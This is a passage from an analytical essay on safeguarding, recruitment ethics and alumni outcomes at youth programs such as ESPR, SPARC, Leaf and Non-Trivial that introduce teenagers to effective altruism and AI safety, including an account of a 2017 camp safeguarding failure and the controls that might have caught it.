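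The American Camp Association recommends one adult for every ten older teenagers. Younger students need more supervision, and for ages 9 to 14 it recommends one adult for every eight overnight campers, according to a table from the University of Texas. ESPR and PAIR have far more staff than that, but the extra staff are little help at night if they are all asleep and nobody knows who is on duty. The English guidance also calls for separate sleeping and washing areas for adults and children, and for each sex. Some students at ESPR and PAIR are adults and shouldn't share a room with students under 18.

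Students and staff also need a contact outside the program. In England, a staff member who disagrees with the safeguarding lead's decision can go directly to the council. When students arrive, organizers should give each of them phone numbers for the council, the police and a children's helpline, since a student with a complaint about the director is unlikely to ask the director for these numbers.

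Parents should consent to each overnight stay, give at least one emergency number (preferably two), and know the camp's address. They should also report allergies, medication and any physical or mental health condition that needs care. To be accredited, American camps must have an adult trained in first aid and resuscitation on duty whenever campers are present.

The emergency plan should cover at least a fire at night, a serious illness and a missing student. ESPR once sent students around London to ask companies for favors, and an activity like that needs a list of who went, a return time and a decision about when to call parents and the police. Texas now requires youth camps to update their plans every year, train staff, explain safety to campers and share the plans with local emergency services, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Signs Texas Summer Camp Safety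 Bills Into Law*. Parents must also get a copy, according to an analysis from the Texas Legislature. Camps elsewhere could do all of this at little cost.

### The ESPR incident of 2017

The best-documented safeguarding failure at one of these programs happened at ESPR in 2017, when the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) helped run it. In 2019, CFAR published a detailed account of its mistakes. By then, several people had publicly made allegations of abuse against a man who had assisted at the camp, and CFAR considered the allegations credible.

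Staff did not know of any abuse allegations when they let him assist. But many of them had found him manipulative at times and dismissive of ordinary ethical standards, and they had already kept him away from some other events, though they had no consistent policy on this. During the camp he invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He had first persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp director for permission. Several other staff members intervened to stop this, but by then the student had decided not to go. CFAR believes that no student was harmed, and the student agrees.

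CFAR then stopped inviting him to youth programs but still invited him to its other events. In January 2018 one of his former partners took allegations of abuse to CFAR's disputes panel, which consisted of an employee and two outside volunteers. The panel recommended against a ban in a report that left out the allegations for privacy reasons. CFAR's leaders accepted the recommendation. That September, after accusers published their accounts online, CFAR banned him provisionally and disbanded the panel. It also told ESPR's students and parents about the allegations, more than a year after the camp.

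| What went wrong | What would probably have caught it |
|---|---|
| Staff distrusted him but let him assist at a youth camp | A written log of minor concerns, which whoever chooses the camp's staff has to read |
| Nobody looked into his past | References from earlier groups and a search of his online writing |
| An employee asked permission for him to take a student to a festival | A ban on inviting students anywhere outside the program, with no exceptions |
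| A student might have left with him | A rule that students leave early only with an adult whom their parents have named |
| CFAR kept him away from young people but not from other events | A report to an outside official, and one decision covering all events |
| The panel recommended against a ban, and leaders didn't learn of the allegations | An investigator from outside the community with experience of abuse cases |

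CFAR's account mentions no conviction, so a criminal record check might have found nothing. But CFAR later concluded that a search of his writing might have shown that several communities had already expelled him.

The log of minor concerns is the most important control in the table. The Department for Education recommends a policy for "low-level" concerns, meaning behavior that breaks the staff code but isn't serious enough to report to the council. Each CFAR staff member may have felt only vaguely uneasy about this man, but someone who read all their concerns together would have had good reason to keep him away from a youth camp.

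CFAR blamed itself for paying too little attention to safety and for lacking procedures that work even when someone is manipulating the staff. It promised to be more careful about whom it invited and made it easier for employees to veto an invitation or register a concern. The employee who had asked for permission left in November 2018. CFAR later stopped running programs for minors, and FABRIC now runs ESPR.

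Some people in the effective altruism community were not satisfied. When CFAR later advertised workshops for adults, one critic wrote that there was still little evidence of better safeguards. Another argued that a school would cut ties with a camp that made these mistakes, and that CFAR deserved no credit for the student's refusal. In a separate discussion, a critic opposed further outreach to high school students without strong assurance that organizers had learned from the incident. Someone who knew staff from the camp replied that CFAR would have stopped the student from going even if the student had not refused. That is plausible, since several people did intervene, but stopping the student depended on the right colleagues hearing about the plan in time. The incident is too old to show how ESPR operates now, so parents should ask FABRIC for its current policies.

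### Contact online

Non-Trivial's community uses Discord, a chat service where group members can usually send each other private messages that moderators can't read. Participants in 2024 were aged 14 to 20, according to *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial*. If former participants stay in the same group as new ones, the age gap will grow every year.

The facilitators are young too. Leaf reports that it and Non-Trivial gave staff roles to 42 young adults in 2026. Students may find it easier to talk to someone close to their own age, but a 20-year-old facilitator can slip into an ordinary friendship with a 17-year-old without noticing. The English guidance says that a code of conduct should cover social media, phone calls and messaging. For an online program, the code could include these rules:

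- Staff write to students only in channels or accounts that the safeguarding lead can read.
- Staff don't connect with students on personal accounts during the program or for a fixed period afterwards, and never while the student is under 18.
- Mentors put individual calls on a shared calendar, and the lead may join any of them.
- Adult participants and alumni use a separate chat group from minors.
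- Students learn in the first session how to block private messages and whom to tell about an unwelcome one.

Recording a mentor's calls would discourage misconduct and provide evidence if someone complained. But a student may mention a family problem or an illness, and the program would have it on video. Some places, including California, also require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. Recording only lectures, with students' cameras off, is safer. Organizers should apply the same rule to AI note-taking tools, which can produce a full transcript without anyone thinking of it as a recording.

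Online programs can have students in many countries. If a student in Brazil tells a facilitator in London that a parent is hitting them, the facilitator can't get help by calling the British police. Before the program starts, an organizer should therefore ask for each student's home address and look up the emergency number and child protection service in each student's country, because finding this information during a crisis could take hours.

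### Students' data

In three application rounds in 2026, Leaf and Non-Trivial received about 11,300 applications and rejected roughly 9,900. They therefore had test scores and personal details from thousands of teenagers who never took part in the main programs. The Department for Education advises organizers to keep personal information no longer than they need it. A program could delete rejected applicants' names and answers after a year and keep anonymous scores for research.

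Programs that track alumni should ask for consent again when students turn 18, because someone who agreed at 15 to let a program follow their career may feel differently as an adult. Leaf, for example, has a database of what more than 500 former participants went on to do, and offers to help other organizations recruit.

Legal requirements vary between countries. In the European Union, for example, the age at which children can agree to an online service's use of their data without a parent's consent ranges from 13 to 16. Organizers can avoid tracking these differences by asking for a parent's consent for everyone under 18, though a legal adviser should still check the forms.

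Privacy law doesn't justify withholding information about danger. In England, for example, data protection rules don't prevent organizers from sharing information to keep a child safe. CFAR's panel withheld the allegations from CFAR's leaders out of concern for privacy, which left the leaders unable to judge how serious the case was.

### Advice and safety records

In 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement, asked anyone planning a program for high school students on effective altruism, longtermism or rationality to fill in a one-minute form. CEA offered organizers advice and introductions to each other. It thought the risks of working with this age group were worth tracking and reducing, but didn't normally justify significantly changing, delaying or shrinking a project. That standard is too relaxed for a residential camp, which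 shouldn't open until it has vetted its staff. CEA has since warned that it may have less capacity to advise. It also can't replace an independent place to report abuse, because it belongs to the same community as many of the organizers.

Non-Trivial wrote new risk assessments in 2024, updated its old ones and had lawyers review them. In 2026, Leaf called the safety record of Non-Trivial's Research Foundations Program excellent because nobody had reported harm from content, ideology or interactions between people on the feedback forms or an anonymous form. Giving students an anonymous form was good, but the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody was harmed.

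Many students who are harmed don't report it. Some blame themselves, some like the person responsible, and some don't want to lose a reference. If ten students are harmed and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them does is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The students most likely to have had a bad experience may also leave before they see the final form. At Non-Trivial, 115 of the 532 accepted students did not complete the program.

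Asking students whether they were harmed can also miss serious warning signs. The student at ESPR in 2017 did not feel harmed and could truthfully have answered no. Organizers would learn more by asking whether any adult from the program messaged the student privately, suggested meeting elsewhere or asked them to keep a secret. They should also send these questions to students who dropped out, and have someone outside the program read the answers.

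## Recruiting minors to a cause: objections, replies and precautions

Some critics are uneasy about adults trying to persuade minors to worry about AI and work on it, even if the program keeps students physically safe. In 2020 Buck Shlegeris wrote that younger people might be easier to "convert", and a commenter on *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* urged him to avoid the word. Shlegeris answered that it was standard marketing language. Another commenter replied that marketers use it for getting people to do something specific, such as buy a product, and that in other contexts readers would think of religion. A third thought the word was especially dangerous when talking about high schoolers, because so many cults and near-cults had formed in neighboring communities.

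An organizer can easily drop the word, but most of the objections are to the practice.

### Deference to impressive adults

Neel Nanda, who thinks ESPR greatly increased the good he will do in his life, still found outreach to high school students more ethically questionable than outreach to undergraduates. He thought teenagers were more impressionable, especially when talking to people they respect. Camps add to the problem by inviting adults students are likely to admire. SPARC's guest speakers have come from OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, Dropbox and Quora, according to Davey. A 16-year-old who dreams of working at OpenAI may not want to tell one of its researchers that an argument about AI is weak.

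One commenter replied that teenagers will pick up somebody's values anyway, so people in effective altruism might as well share theirs, carefully. Nanda disagreed, because most teenagers are never pushed this strongly and deliberately toward any set of ideas. Another commenter added that effective altruism makes demands on more of a person's life than most other values do, and that people who adopt it are more likely to stay with it.

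Nanda is right that intensity matters, but confirmation classes and the youth wings of political parties also deliberately influence some teenagers. Adults mostly tolerate these because everyone knows what the organizers want. The comparison therefore supports being open about a program's aims more than it supports leaving teenagers alone.

A talk at Harvard in March 2026 gives some idea of how much a single event can change people's views. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after, as described in *Views on AI Existential Risk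 Before and After a Public Event*. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

The mean answer, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which overstates the shift, because most people did not change their answer. The biggest changes were among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine moved up and six did not change. Of the ten self-described experts, two moved down and none moved up.

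Newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. People who changed their estimates tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares interpret this link as a sign that participants were updating their beliefs, but a charismatic speaker could produce the same result. An hour spent on a question that divides experts should teach students that the question is hard, as well as some of the arguments. If students leave one talk much more confident, the organizer should wonder whether they noticed the difficulty.

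The survey is weak evidence about teenagers. About 180 people attended the talk, and 89 completed both questionnaires. Of those 89, four were undergraduates and 13 were retired. They had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and 93 percent agreed beforehand that reducing this risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The survey had no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Still, most teenagers on an introductory course are newcomers too, and they will probably find it harder than the retired attendees did to disagree with the speaker.

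### When the worldview takes over

A teenager who comes to believe that AI may soon kill everyone can find it hard to care about anything else. Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* describes how this belief affected some adults. Brennan, a member of the rationality community who considers it healthy on the whole, interviewed ten people with links to small groups on its edges, several of which became abusive. The community admires people who "take ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies. It also teaches people to distrust ordinary experts. Some members then look for someone who seems wiser than the experts and let that person think for them.

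Fear of AI made matters worse. Members couldn't see the point of becoming a nurse or a novelist if humanity was about to end, but many lacked the skills for AI safety research. They joined any project that would have them, and the unlucky ones ended up in a harmful group. Most people in these groups already had no job, poor mental health or no family support. Students at selective programs are usually better off, but an organizer can't assume that all of them are.

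Flattery can make a worldview more attractive. Selective programs tell teenagers that they are exceptional and that hardly anyone is working on the most important problems. In a discussion of a similar pitch in the comments on *Announcing Non-Trivial* (2022), one reader warned that cults and scams also claim to have rare and important information. The reader thought effective altruists had good grounds for their claim but should always explain them.

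A young effective altruist, Arjun, describes a milder experience in *The Road You Might Want To Take*. Arjun was struggling with what to do after school, and joining a community of people doing something important seemed like a "no-brainer". Effective altruism quickly became part of Arjun's identity. Arjun now thinks adults should have described their worldview more and prescribed it less, which might have been better for Arjun's mental health. Arjun adds that discussions of AI safety probably did more harm than effective altruism in general. Jonah Boucher, who runs Leaf and Non-Trivial, replied that both programs were thinking about these problems and offered to talk.

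Other people are very glad they found these ideas young. In a group chat of people who had been effective altruists in high school, one who discovered the ideas at 13 said life would have been much worse without them. Another had few friends for most of his life but now had plenty. A third moved out of the family home at 17, soon had many people from the community nearby, and said life immediately improved. But this person also thought belonging to only one community was almost always bad. A professor in the chat worried that people under 25 could become quite unhappy if they took the lesson about maximizing too far.

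The chat's organizer could only invite people they were still in touch with, so anyone the movement had hurt and driven away was probably missing. Nanda's account is useful here because he had an excellent time at ESPR but knew others who had pretty negative experiences, more often with the rationality material than with effective altruism.

Leaf has seen some harm too. In *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, Jamie Harris wrote that its 2022 residential program had produced anecdotal "evidence of overwhelmingness". When a reader asked for details, Harris replied in a private message, so outsiders don't know how many students felt overwhelmed, or whether the cause was the subject of extinction, moral pressure or long days. Harris may have wanted to protect the students' privacy, but he could have helped other organizers by giving a number and a general cause without identifying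 anyone.

### Anxiety about AI

Researchers have studied young people's distress about climate change for longer than their distress about AI. A 2021 survey led by the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman asked 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries how they felt about climate change. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried, and more than 45 percent said their feelings affected their daily lives. Those who thought their governments were failing to respond tended to be more distressed.

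AI may affect students differently from climate change, about which scientists largely agree. Students who hear that AI might cause extinction also hear that many experts think it won't, which may reassure some and leave others unsure how frightened to be. Students may also worry that AI will hurt their job prospects, as about half of the undergraduates in the 2024 Harvard survey did. A student who becomes upset in a session on superintelligence may be thinking about whether learning to program is still worthwhile.

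The climate survey can't show that distrust of governments causes distress, since distress may make people judge governments more harshly. It still makes sense to teach what researchers, companies and governments are doing about AI alongside the risks. Instructors should also tell students that preventing a catastrophe isn't their personal responsibility, and schedule the session for a morning when staff have time to talk afterwards.

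Brennan's interviews suggest another precaution, which is to give students something to make. Groups that programmed, wrote for the public or built things mostly stayed healthy, while groups whose members spent hours analyzing each other's minds often did not. One man, who was depressed and unemployed when he joined a shared house for young rationalists, told himself every morning that humanity's future depended on his getting up and learning to program. The house helped him recover and gain real skills, though he later thought that nobody could live like that forever. A camp can also end any late-night session that has turned into examining one student's motives.

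### Curiosity and ordinary achievement

Early commitment can also narrow a student's life in less dramatic ways. Shlegeris worried that students would give up intellectual hobbies and that the rationality community could make young people feel alienated from society. They might then stop trying in classes they considered pointless and do worse in university admissions. Another commenter on *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* feared that teenagers would follow standard career recommendations into jobs they disliked or did badly, because they know less than adults about their own skills and interests.

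Jessica McCurdy, who had helped run Yale's effective altruism group and taught some high school students, thought a good curriculum could greatly reduce the loss of hobbies. It would teach students how to keep up their altruism without exhausting themselves, and why activities outside effective altruism are valuable. But she shared Shlegeris's worries about the rationality community, and thought the drawbacks of a program focused purely on rationality outweighed its benefits.

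Many Leaf and Non-Trivial alumni are at famous universities, which suggests that these programs rarely ruin students' grades. But the programs chose students who were already doing very well, and a student whose grades collapsed would be less likely to answer an alumni survey. Lost curiosity is even harder to detect. One winner of Non-Trivial's fellowship wrote that the experience had shown them that nothing was stopping them from contributing right away, and they continued to work on security for AI companies. This student gained confidence and a direction, but outsiders can't tell whether they also gave up something they would have enjoyed more, and the student may not know either.

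### Scholarships as inducements

A critic could say that a teenager who is offered thousands of dollars to hear about a cause is not choosing freely. Harris suspected that money makes a big difference to who responds to advertisements. In *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA*, he noted that Leaf's paid advertisements on Instagram had done badly while Atlas and Non-Trivial had done much better, and guessed that their financial incentives were a large part of the reason. (Leaf also had technical problems with its account.)

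A SPARC attendee whom Atlas had rejected argued that many Atlas Fellows came from families who could easily pay for university, and that an unconditional $5,000 would have attracted equally good applicants. A defender replied that rich parents don't help a student if they won't pay, and that a scholarship could free a young person from dull paid work to do research. Another commenter asked why, in that case, Atlas restricted the money to academic expenses.

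Research ethics committees worry about payment when it persuades people to take a risk they would otherwise refuse. Ten days at a well-run camp carries little risk, so the scholarship alone doesn't seem to wrong anyone. The greater danger is that a student who has accepted a large gift will later feel obliged to agree with the people who gave it. The student's family may also ask fewer questions.

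Prizes raise a different problem because students have to please judges to win them. A flat $500 for every participant rewards attendance, while a $10,000 award for the best project gives students a reason to choose a topic the judges care about and to sound more certain than they are. An organizer who wants to help students with little money should therefore pay everyone the same amount or pay according to need. The organizer should also say in writing that students keep the money even if they leave early or reject everything they hear.

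### What parents are told

Harris published figures for two of Leaf's 2023 programs, a summer residential and an online history course. He advertised both for "smart, curious, and ambitiously altruistic" teenagers. Neither program's page discussed effective altruism, but Leaf's "About" page and FAQ did, for transparency. After offering students a place, Leaf sent them a consent form that asked, among other things, whether they had heard of effective altruism before hearing about the program. Of the 120 students who filled it in, 63 answered yes and 57 answered no or maybe. Those 57 may have first seen the term on this form, unless they had read the "About" page.

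Harris did not hide the connection, and a history course doesn't need a long account of its organizer's philosophy on its front page. But most parents who glance at a course for their child will read only the page with the dates and the price, and Leaf could easily have mentioned the connection there in a sentence.

Students for High-Impact Charity, the earlier schools program, used the term "effective altruism" sparingly because it thought the term might put off some teachers and parents. It also wanted to keep trouble at either the program or the movement from damaging the other's reputation. It did mention effective altruism on its website and gave teachers a book about it. One reader called the decision mildly dishonest. Parents have good reason to want to know a fact that an organizer leaves out because they might object to it.

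Like FABRIC's camps, Leaf's courses look different to different audiences. A site for effective altruists lists *Leaf Summer 2026* under the cause area "Building effective altruism" and includes increased engagement with the movement among its benefits, though the site may have chosen these categories without asking Leaf. The promotional text in *Do you know exceptional high school students?* offers "impact ecosystem on-ramps", which few parents would recognize as introductions to a network of organizations, many connected with effective altruism.

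University groups do this too. In 2023 the Anchorage Daily News reported that Gabriel Mukobi, who ran an AI safety group at Stanford, had advertised its seminar in an email that warned of human extinction and offered free bubble tea but didn't mention effective altruism or longtermism. A Stanford professor who taught a class on existential risk thought people could have genuine concerns about AI without accepting effective altruism. That is a fair defense of Mukobi's email, since an AI course can be taught without effective altruism and his readers were adults. When students are minors, their parents also need to know which community their child is likely to join if the course goes well.

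A commenter on Shlegeris's post said parents might object to changes such as a teenager giving away pocket money, moving abroad or switching careers. The commenter feared that angry parents would organize against such programs, but knew a teacher whose effective altruism club at a specialist mathematics school seemed to be going well. Parents' objections aren't always right, and a 17-year-old is entitled to read philosophy that the family dislikes. A program should therefore give students and parents the same information, so that they can at least argue about the same facts.

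A parent needs to know who pays for the program and why, what the staff believe, how much time students will spend on it, and what happens afterwards. Leaf's donors have changed, for example. In an appeal on Manifund, Leaf reported that it was running mostly on a grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, with £16,616 from parents in 2024. A short statement on the program's main page could cover all of this:

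> Most of our staff are involved in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. Many of them think AI could cause human extinction, but many experts disagree. About a third of our classes are on this subject. Our largest donor supports us because it hopes some students will work on AI risk. Students don't have to agree with us, and we won't suggest jobs or share their details unless they ask. Here are the full reading list and the names of our donors.

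In 2026, Leaf and Non-Trivial's application forms produced over 15,000 newsletter subscriptions for six outside organizations, according to *Help us find and support the world's most talented*. A teenager may think that ticking the newsletter box will improve their chances of getting in. Organizers can avoid this by offering the newsletters only after they announce admissions decisions.

### Teaching or recruiting

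Philosophers have tried to distinguish indoctrination from teaching in four main ways. Some look at the teacher's aim. Ivan Snook argued in *Indoctrination and Education* (1972) that teachers indoctrinate when they intend students to believe something regardless of the evidence. Others look at the method, such as using repetition or fear in place of reasons. A third group looks at the content, especially when a teacher presents a disputed doctrine as known fact. A fourth group looks at the result, and asks whether students can still take contrary evidence seriously.

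An organizer should check the teacher's intentions, the teaching method, the content and the effect on students, because none of these is enough alone. A sincere teacher can close students' minds by accident, children learn multiplication tables by repetition without harm, and a good class can discuss a disputed doctrine openly.

Joel Feinberg's essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) adds a concern about what students do with their beliefs. Feinberg argued that adults hold some rights in trust for children. A child can't yet choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate the child's right to choose later by closing off options early. One of his main examples was the US Supreme Court's decision to let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. Claudia Mills later objected that no upbringing can keep every future open, since a child who practices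 the violin for years gives up other things.

Mills is right, and a camp that avoided influencing anybody would have nothing to teach. But some of the choices a course can influence are much harder to reverse than which book to read. A British 16-year-old who drops chemistry, for example, will find it hard to study medicine. Instructors should therefore be slow to give advice about which subjects to take, and should suggest that students talk to a teacher who knows them.

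A program can pass all these tests and still recruit, just as a physics teacher can hope that students will become physicists. One can find out how much recruitment matters to organizers by asking whether a student who understood the arguments about AI risk and then became a dentist would count as a success to them.

The table applies the four tests to SPARC as Davey described it in 2018 and to Non-Trivial's first online course, from 2022.

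| Test | SPARC, 2018 | Non-Trivial's first course, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Mixed: some founders wanted to interest students in AI alignment, while the director also wanted to make them "more complete and more human" | Openly to increase the number of people working on the most important problems |
| Method | Discussion and many activities, but for two weeks among adults whom students admired | Lessons of 5 to 10 minutes, taken alone, with quizzes that marked answers right or wrong |
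| Content | Much mathematics, with some classes on AI and existential risk | Expected value, donations, prejudice and careers, including disputed judgments |
| Result | Not known | Not known |

Non-Trivial's course did worse on teaching method. One tester answered a question that had no clear right answer, and the site displayed "not quite". The tester thought such questions shouldn't have wrong answers unless the designers wanted to impose their authority. Another reader felt that compulsory quizzes implied that "these people know better; I'm here to be judged". The designers answered that users liked the quizzes more than any other feature and could skip one by entering a dummy answer. A high school student praised the course for "subtly" teaching the principles of effective altruism, though a critic might object to that subtlety.

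Students could leave the online course by closing a browser tab, but they couldn't leave SPARC without telling an adult. Disagreeing at the camp could also mean disappointing someone they admired or a new friend. SPARC taught less doctrine than the course, and taught it better, but it needed stronger precautions because it had far more power over its students.

Non-Trivial has since replaced the course with fellowships in which students choose their own problem. The EA Forum used to describe the program's purpose as introducing teenagers to the core ideas of effective altruism, and now describes it as helping them start projects.

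### Precautions and how to check them

In 2024 Non-Trivial reviewed whether participants were forming their own views, particularly about ideas associated with effective altruism. According to *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial*, the staff then rewrote the worksheets and curriculum, added more criticism of effective altruism, and held events and online discussions about that criticism. They also changed the prize criteria so that judges would not favor any particular cause.

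This is more than most programs have announced, and the staff evidently found things to fix. However, they reviewed their own program and published only a summary. For 2025 they planned to ask students whether they agreed with the statement "I felt empowered to choose the problem I research", but had not yet set a target. A student can feel empowered while choosing exactly what the staff would like, so it would also be useful to compare the problem each student named on the application with the one they finally chose. If nearly all the changes are toward the staff's favorite causes, the staff should find out whether those students can explain the best argument against their new choice.

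| Precaution | How to check it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of effective altruism in the curriculum | Ask a published critic to read the materials | The critic's main objection is missing |
| Judging that favors no cause | Have outsiders rescore a sample of projects | The program's judges rate AI projects higher than the outsiders do |
| The option to miss sessions on catastrophe | Count who uses it, and ask anonymously whether students felt free to | Students wanted to leave but stayed |
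| Speakers who disagree | Poll students anonymously before, between and after the talks | Students move toward whoever spoke last |
| A delay before any career request | Record who first raised the subject, and when | A staff member raised it during the program |

Critics should come from outside because supporters tend to pick objections they can already answer. Non-Trivial now lets partner organizations sponsor awards for particular topics, which gives students a financial reason to choose those topics. These awards came to $7,000 in 2026, compared with $42,000 in general scholarships, so the effect is probably small, but it will grow if sponsors add more.

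Students can comfortably skip a session only if there is another activity at the same time. If the alternative is sitting alone in a dormitory, most will attend anyway and some will be miserable. Staff should announce the topic a day ahead, offer another class and not ask students why they are skipping.

Speakers who disagree should have equal time and similar prestige, since students will usually side with a famous researcher over a graduate student, whatever the arguments. To check whether speaking order affects students' views, an organizer with 30 students could have 15 hear the worried speaker first and 15 hear the skeptic first, then swap. Suppose the average estimate of the risk starts at 20 percent in both groups, then moves to 40 percent in one and 10 percent in the other after the first talk. If those figures reverse after the second talk, the students are following the last speaker.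 If both groups end up at about the same figure, the order made little difference, and the students may have weighed the arguments. With groups this small, only a large gap between them would be good evidence that order mattered.

A delay before asking students to work on AI risk is the hardest precaution for these programs to accept, because many of their donors want recruits. Many alumni were surely pleased when Leaf and Non-Trivial referred them to other organizations, and a strict ban on career advice would deny help to a 17-year-old who has to choose a degree next month. A workable rule would let staff answer any career question a student asks, but not raise the subject of working on AI risk until six months after the program or the student's 18th birthday, whichever is later. By then the student has gone back to old friends, other teachers and schoolwork, and will find it easier to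 say no.

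## What participants do afterwards

Most students finish these programs with a year or two of school left. The usual next steps are mainly for people aged 18 or over, so a keen 16-year-old can easily lose touch with AI safety while waiting.

### The next steps

This table gives the usual ages of participants. Individual programs may set their own minimum age, so an organizer should check it before referring a 17-year-old.

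| Next step | What it is | Usual age |
|---|---|---|
| University group | Students meet weekly to discuss AI safety, and some go on to research | 18 and over, though some groups admit outsiders |
| Bootcamp, such as ML4Good | About a week of full-time residential training | Adults planning a career in the field |
| Research training, such as SPAR, ERA or MATS | An experienced researcher supervises a project for weeks or months | Undergraduates and older |
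| Campaigning, such as with Encode | Young people lobby for laws or organize others to do so | Often open to high school students |
| Employment | Paid work at a nonprofit, company or government body | 18 and over, usually after some university |

University groups usually start people on an introductory course. In one year, the AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech received over 160 applications and ran 16 discussion groups of six to eight students, which met for 90 minutes a week. After six weeks, students could apply to its research programs. According to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, more than 90 percent of the group's organizers and engaged members had taken the course, but fewer than 20 percent of those who took it became engaged members. If 30 camp alumni joined groups like this and became engaged at the same rate, at most five would stay involved. The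 number would probably be higher, since camp alumni already know they like the subject.

Those who stay can find work in the field. Georgia Tech lists Anthropic, METR and the UK AI Security Institute among the places that have hired the group's alumni. Participants don't always go into safety work, though. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) described university clubs that taught machine learning and helped members get jobs at AI start-ups as well as safety nonprofits.

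Some university groups admit people from outside the university. Anyone can apply to the introductory course at MAIA, the MIT group, though MIT students get preference. In summer the course moves online, in sections of about six people, so it could suit someone who has just finished high school.

*This summer, four more ML4Good bootcamps are coming to Europe!* reports that ML4Good alumni have gone on to the European Commission and MATS, among other places. The free eight-day bootcamps have a governance track as well as a technical one, which makes them an option for students who don't code.

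Research training usually comes later. ERA, a fellowship in which people work on their own research problem, has supported more than 200 fellows, according to its *Alumni outcomes*. *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists an Oxford mathematics undergraduate who had already worked with Redwood Research and was due to move on to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A 17-year-old at a camp could get that far in a few years, but would probably need some research experience first.

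Employers outside AI safety want the same students. SPARC's 2026 appeal on Manifund mentions guest talks from Stripe and Citadel, a class on markets taught by a former Jane Street trader, and $120,000 from sponsors in quantitative trading. SPARC says it doesn't want to depend on those sponsors alone. Trading firms recruit heavily from mathematics competitions, and an alumnus with no AI safety contacts at university may find a job at one of these firms much easier to picture than a career in research.

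### How programs pass students on

In 2026, Leaf and Non-Trivial had made over 1,500 individual referrals by September, and hundreds more through posts on Discord. One student can account for several referrals, and the total doesn't measure how many students applied for anything or were accepted.

The 15,000 newsletter sign-ups are a much weaker connection. Students subscribed through the application form, and almost nine in ten applicants didn't get a place, so most subscribers probably never took part in the main programs. In winter the six organizations were 80,000 Hours, Clearer Thinking, the Center for AI Safety, High-Impact Medicine, Rational Animations (which makes educational videos) and Giving What We Can (which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity). Only the Center for AI Safety works entirely on AI risk. *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort* values a subscription at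 roughly $5 to $11, which is plausible as the price of an advertisement but doesn't help a funder judge any effect on careers.

Leaf's handover to Non-Trivial is more substantial. Leaf sent on 43 winter graduates, 13 percent of those who earned certificates. Non-Trivial had earlier rejected more than half of the 43. If all 43 took up places, they made up 8 percent of that year's intake to the Research Foundations Program. The two organizations take students of similar ages and share a director, so a student can move between them within weeks.

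Referring a student to a university group is harder because the student may not know where they will study until a year or more after the program. An organizer can email alumni in the month universities confirm places to ask where they are going and offer to introduce them to someone in the local group. This takes a few hours a year and would help with the problem Ben Todd raised, that a school student has to find a group before anyone can suggest concrete next steps.

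### What is known about alumni

Leaf and Non-Trivial have traced what more than 500 recent alumni went on to do. They found dozens of publications, medals at science olympiads, nonprofits working in several countries, and research at MATS, SPAR and ERA. More than 40 alumni have a named role at an effective altruism or AI safety organization.

Assuming that those 40 are among the 500, about 8 percent of the traced alumni have such a role. But Leaf alone had over 3,000 course alumni on its mailing list by the end of summer 2025. If none of the untraced alumni has such a role, the share is closer to 1 percent. The real figure is probably in between. People with an impressive position are easier to find and more likely to reply, but some untraced alumni may also work in AI safety. Many of the untraced alumni are still at school, so it is too early to tell what they will do. Leaf and Non-Trivial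 offer their full outcome data on request, and a funder should ask how many people they tried to trace as well as how many they found.

The 40 roles include fellowships and positions in student groups as well as jobs, and some are at organizations that work on biosecurity, charitable giving or food supplies after a global disaster. Several are at places that train or recruit other people, such as MATS, SPAR and university effective altruism groups. Yixiong Hao, who co-directs the Georgia Tech group, says he can do more in the next few years by convincing capable people to work on AI safety than by working on it directly. That may be true for him, but if most alumni recruit the next cohort, and most of that cohort does the same, a program can report many successes while few people work on AI safety directly.

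Students' plans at the end of a course are easier to collect than data on what they do later. In winter 2026, Leaf's students rated how much their career plans had changed at 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, up from 4.7 in the previous cohort, and nearly half chose a number above 5. Many said they had discovered careers they hadn't known existed, in animal welfare and biosecurity as well as AI safety. Leaf's staff think the rating rose partly because these students arrived less committed to a particular degree than the summer group. Plans made at 17 can easily change again, and the ratings alone don't show whether the course caused the change.

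Public information about what camp alumni do is mostly anecdotal. SPARC has had roughly 450 places since 2012, but in its appeal it says only that alumni have founded companies with high valuations and published notable research. An early example in Davey is AlphaSheets, a start-up that built a programmable spreadsheet for finance. ESPR describes its alumni as composing music, founding start-ups, researching AI, and writing science fiction and new theorems. Most of them are still at university or younger. Neither camp reports how many of its alumni work on AI, so outsiders can't calculate the proportion.

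### Alumni who build frontier AI

The SPARC alumnus with the most influence on AI is probably Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI and now leads Meta's AI work. He attended in about 2014, after a year as an engineer at Quora and shortly before he started at MIT. He discusses the camp in *An Interview with Scale AI CEO Alex Wang About the Data Pillar for AI* (Thompson, 2024). The transcript spells its name "Spark", but Wang names Paul Christiano as one of the organizers.

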